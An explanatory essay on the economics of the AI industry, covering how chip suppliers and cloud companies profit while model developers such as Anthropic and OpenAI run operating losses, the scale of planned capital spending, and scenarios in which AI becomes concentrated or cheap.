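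A three-month lead can still be worth a lot. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $6.7 billion a quarter left after the cost of serving customers, and its other computing cost about $3 billion a quarter. Customers who want the best available model for programming or analysis may happily pay for that lead, but someone who wants a routine email translated has no reason to, because free models have been good enough at that for years. A three-month lead is also a larger gap in ability when progress is fast.

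Open-weight models cost money to produce and run. Sharp and colleagues point out that users still need chips, engineers and the expertise to apply a model, which favours organisations with more money. Developers that give away weights also earn little when other companies run their models. If they stopped publishing their best models, companies that sell closed models would face much less pressure on price.

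### Who earns the money

So far, the companies that supply AI developers have made far more profit than the developers. The table uses company accounts, except for OpenAI, whose figures come from leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. TSMC (Nvidia's main manufacturer) and SK Hynix also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so not all of their profit comes from AI.

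| | What it supplies | Revenue | Profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (2025) | Chip designs | $216bn | $120bn | 56% |
| TSMC (2025) | Chip manufacturing | $122bn | $55bn | 45% |
| SK Hynix (2025) | Memory chips | $68bn | $30bn | 44% |
| Amazon's cloud business (2025) | Rented computing | $129bn | $46bn (operating) | 35% |
| Anthropic (January–September 2026) | AI models | $33bn | −$1.3bn (operating) | −4% |
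| OpenAI (2025) | AI models | $13bn | −$21bn (operating) | −160% |

Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix earn so much because developers want more advanced chips than the industry can make. In the terms of Benzell and colleagues' model, chips are currently the bottleneck, but bottlenecks can disappear. SK Hynix lost about $7 billion in 2023, during a glut of memory chips, and Nvidia now faces competition from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

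Some of the suppliers' profit also comes from investors rather than from people who use AI. In 2025, OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. This alone exceeded OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue, so investors must have covered the difference. If they stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft and its chip suppliers would quickly lose revenue.

Suppliers have begun to carry some of this risk. A group that includes Bank of America and Blackstone is funding a new company to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic can't pay, according to Dina.

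Cloud companies can profit from AI models sold by their competitors. Citing a draft of the filing, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to pay $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's. Google therefore earns money even when a customer chooses Anthropic's Claude over its own Gemini. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic.

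Application companies, at the end of the chain, turn models into finished products such as coding assistants or tools for lawyers. Few publish accounts. Many pay model developers by the token but charge customers a fixed subscription, so they lose money on a customer who pays $20 a month and uses $30 worth of tokens. Falling model prices help them, but they also compete with suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their own applications. Microsoft has it easier because it can add AI to office software that hundreds of millions of people already use.

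### Technology firms as heavy users of capital

The largest cloud companies no longer fit the winner-take-all account, which describes firms that need little equipment. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reports that for 2026 Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, twice their combined profit in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to about $1 million per employee, compared with about $67,000 at General Motors in 2024.

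AI developers can appear to need little capital because other companies own their machines. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, less than 3% of its revenue. The company is starting to buy more of the chips it uses, so its capital spending should rise.

The owners of this equipment have to earn a lot from it before they make a profit in the strict sense. Suppose the four companies spend all $740 billion on data centres, and chips and other equipment make up 80% of the cost, Tully's figure for a typical data centre. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings last 25, one year's spending adds about $124 billion a year in depreciation. If shareholders also want a 10% return, the total is nearly $200 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue, at the third-quarter rate, is $108 billion a year.

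The comparison is too harsh, because data centres also run advertising systems and ordinary cloud services, and part of Amazon's spending is on warehouses. But it means that some of the future income from AI will be only a normal return on capital. For example, a pension fund that earns 8% on $1 billion invested in a data centre is making an ordinary return, not winner-take-all profits.

Heavy spending could still protect the largest companies from competition, because few others can find $200 billion a year. But a newcomer doesn't necessarily need that much money of its own. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from the example of Anthropic, founded only in 2021, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast leading developers add computing power. Investors may be less willing to fund a company that hasn't yet built a competitive model.

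### How AI could become concentrated or cheap

The AI industry would probably become concentrated if faster research widened the leaders' advantage from months to years, particularly if they kept their best models to themselves. It could also become concentrated without a technical breakthrough, if investors stopped funding the weaker developers or open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models. The remaining companies could then charge far more than the cost of serving customers and spend less on competing with one another. Most of the gain would go to their shareholders, including founders, employees and the cloud companies that invested in them.

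For AI to become a cheap commodity, several developers would have to stay within a few months of one another, and most customers would have to decide that slightly older models are good enough. Chips would also have to become more plentiful, because otherwise chipmakers would keep much of the saving. As Barr describes this outcome, start-ups and small businesses get the same quality of AI as everyone else. People in countries with no AI companies would also gain, and investors who had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion would probably lose a lot of money.

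Cheap AI wouldn't benefit everyone, because it would also make replacing workers cheaper, as it does in Jackson and Kanik's model. Barr adds that competition between AI companies can't reduce inequality by itself, because labour and capital markets also affect who gets the gains.

AI models could also become cheap while profits stay concentrated in other companies. In the late 1990s, companies such as Global Crossing laid so much fibre-optic cable that the price of sending data collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but internet users got cheap connections, and Google and Facebook later built very profitable businesses that relied on them. If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders might do badly while Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with their existing customers and data centres, do very well.
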